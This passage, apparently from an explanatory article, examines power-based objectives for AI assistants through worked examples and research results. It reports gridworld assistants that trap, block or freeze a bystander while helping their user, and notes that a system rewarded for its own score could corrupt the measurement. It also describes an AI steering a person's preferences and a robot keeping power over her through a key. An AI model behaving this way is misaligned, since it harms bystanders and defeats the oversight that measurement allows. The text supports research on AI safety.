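2. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so what happens can't reveal more about the goal than her actions convey.
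3. Empowerment is the maximum over every way of acting, and the way she actually acts is one of them.

The floor assumes that her possible goals are equally likely and that no run of events satisfies two of them.

A machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each button delivers the drink on its label nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. A customer is equally likely to want either drink. When a cup appears, an observer learns which drink she wanted, which is worth 1 bit, and when no cup appears he learns nothing. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits. An observer who guesses from the drink is right at least 90 per cent of the time, which gives a lower bound on goal revelation of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

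Now somebody swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. If the customer keeps pressing the button labeled with the drink she wants, an observer can infer her goal from the cup just as well as before, but she never gets the right drink. Her capability for each goal is zero, and so is the floor.

| What the person has | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
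|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, attainable for certain | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Seven switches that affect none of those goals | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| The drinks machine, wired correctly | 0.53 bits | 0.9 bits | At least 0.9 bits |
| The drinks machine, wired backwards | 0 bits | 0.9 bits | At least 0.9 bits |

The switches and the miswired machine show flaws in different measures. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, and one that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to repair the wiring. A real customer would probably learn to press the other button after one wrong drink, but learning this is harder when the interface is complicated or the wiring keeps changing.

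Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing in 2022 that scrambling a device's keys doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results. Reddy and colleagues therefore also rewarded the device for getting clear commands, since people tend to give noisier ones through a confusing interface. Scoring whether people attain their goals addresses the problem without assuming anything about how they react to confusion.

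To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible goals. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the average floor was 0.274 bits. The inequalities necessarily held in all 50,000 states.

Which of the 50 states scored highest often depended on the measure. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. The differences were usually small, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, and nobody had scrambled the controls, so the simulation left out the two problems that make the measures differ most.

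Capability is also hard to measure in practice, because a log of what people did doesn't show what they would have attained with other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on goal revelation that requires only two averages from a system's logs. One is how often users get what they are pursuing, and the other is how many of the possible goals a session satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them.

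Suppose there are ten possible goals, a typical session satisfies two of them, and users attain theirs 80 per cent of the time. A goal picked at random would be satisfied 20 per cent of the time, and the formula converts the gap between 80 and 20 per cent into at least 1.2 bits. If that figure fell from year to year, it could be a sign of gradual disempowerment.

However, a system that always denied users their own goal while satisfying two others would still score 0.32 bits on this measure, so an analyst has to check separately that users succeed more often than chance. Someone also has to label the goal each user was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would give it a reason to corrupt the measurement. They don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual human power would be a safe objective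 for an AI.

### One user's gain and a bystander's loss

An assistant that protects its user's power can still take power from a bystander, as it often did in the 5 × 5 grids that Yang and colleagues generated. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached the old one. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

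To score a position, the program had everyone move at random for three steps and estimated how much a person's first move affected where she ended up. A bystander therefore didn't score zero merely because she was determined to go one way. The reference assistant acted at random, and the researchers used 100 layouts for each type of trained assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it raised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it served the user's inferred goal |
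|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes ended up stuck on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counted as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed her.

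The power to freeze the bystander made the biggest difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant serving the user's goal froze her because her movements got in the way. An assistant raising the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation assumed that she would move at random. So the lower figure seems to depend on a detail of the calculation rather than on concern for the bystander.

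The percentages aren't estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes where they could trap the user, so the assistant could always help by moving things. The bystander also never learned to avoid the assistant or complain about it.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to raise the *sum* of the two people's empowerment. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached her goals. Counting everyone's power helps, but someone has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up. Heitzig and Potham's ξ is one way to make that decision, though they haven't tested it on a grid like this.

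### Beth's door and the clerk's dial

Protecting everyone's power-to nearly prevents an AI from having much power over anyone by locking a door. Ignoring delay, Beth has 1 bit of individual human power when she can either stay in or go out, and 0 bits when the door is locked. These values don't depend on her plans, so a robot with this objective has a reason to unlock the door even on an evening when she would never have tried it.

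But suppose the robot keeps the only key and always opens the door when she asks. Her capability for going out is 1, because the calculation uses the robot's actual policy. She has the full 1 bit, even though her options, like those of Mill's wife, depend on someone else's good behaviour, and the robot could lock her in at any time.

To correct this, Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers make the robot assume it may break down or turn into a system that tries to *reduce* human power. If it had to assume a one in ten chance that it would refuse to open the door, Beth's capability for going out would be 0.9 and her power log₂(1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.86 bits. Giving her a key would bring her power back to 1 bit, so the robot would have a reason to give up some of its power over her.

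The clerk who sets the heater dial is a harder case. Her score depends on what she would do if she wanted something different from what the AI told her:

| How the clerk would act | What the AI tells her | Her individual human power |
|---|---|---|
| She would disobey if she wanted the other setting | Anything | 1 bit |
| She would obey whatever she wanted | Always "on" | 0 bits |
| She would obey whatever she wanted | "On" or "off", by coin toss | −1 bit |
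| She would obey whatever she wanted | Whichever setting she asked for | 1 bit |

If a clerk obeys a robot out of habit, a robot protecting her power has a reason to stop giving her orders, or to find out what she wants before giving them. It has little reason to break her habit, because a clerk who always obeys a helpful AI scores as well as one who thinks for herself. Assuming the robot might go wrong would again make a difference, because her ability to refuse would then matter.

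Protecting what people can do doesn't limit influence over what they *want*. Suppose an AI persuades Beth that she would rather stay in every evening. She keeps her 1 bit because she could still go out if she wanted to, even though the AI has determined how she spends her evenings. The calculation leaves out her real goals, so the robot doesn't have to guess them, but a change in them also doesn't affect the score. A robot with this objective would therefore neither gain nor lose anything by persuading her to stay in.

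### When one person's option is power over another

If the lock on Beth's door belongs to Ada instead of an AI, being able to lock Beth in is part of Ada's power-to, and the formula counts it like any other option. An AI that protects everyone's power-to might therefore protect Ada's power over Beth.

Suppose Ada can lock or unlock the door and can also switch some lamps on or off, and that each arrangement of the lock and lamps is one of her possible goals. Half of these goals require a locked door. Since the formula averages over Ada's goals, Beth's capability for going out is 1/2, and her power is log₂(1 + 1/4) ≈ 0.32 bits. If a robot removes the lock, Beth rises to 1 bit and Ada loses 1 bit. With ξ = 1, the aggregate is:

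| Lamps Ada controls | Aggregate if she keeps the lock | Aggregate if the robot removes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When Ada has other things to control, the formula's aversion to inequality favours Beth, and the robot should remove the lock. But if the lock is all Ada has, removing it would take away her last choice between two options, which the formula protects most strongly. The robot would then leave the lock in place, and Ada would keep control over Beth's freedom.

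The obvious fix, removing goals like "Beth is locked in" from Ada's list, would require the robot to recognise which goals involve controlling other people and which of those are acceptable. A parent who puts a gate across the stairs, for example, also limits what someone else can do. Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure that relies as little as possible on such judgements, which is part of its appeal as a general rule for AI.

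Their example of money raises the same difficulty. They suggest that a person's power in bits might rise in proportion to her wealth if she could pay other people to make independent choices in her favour. If each payment buys one choice between two options, ten payments give her 10 bits. All ten are power over somebody by Dahl's definition, since the people she pays would otherwise have chosen for themselves. That may be harmless if they are glad of the work. If they can't afford to refuse, the measure should show a loss for them, but only if their listed goals include keeping both their income and their choice.

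Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot averse to inequality would be especially reluctant to give one person the means to harm another. They don't analyze this formally, and they say they didn't investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. They think studying this ability will take both game theory and experiments with real people, because a purely rational model would leave out people's mistakes.
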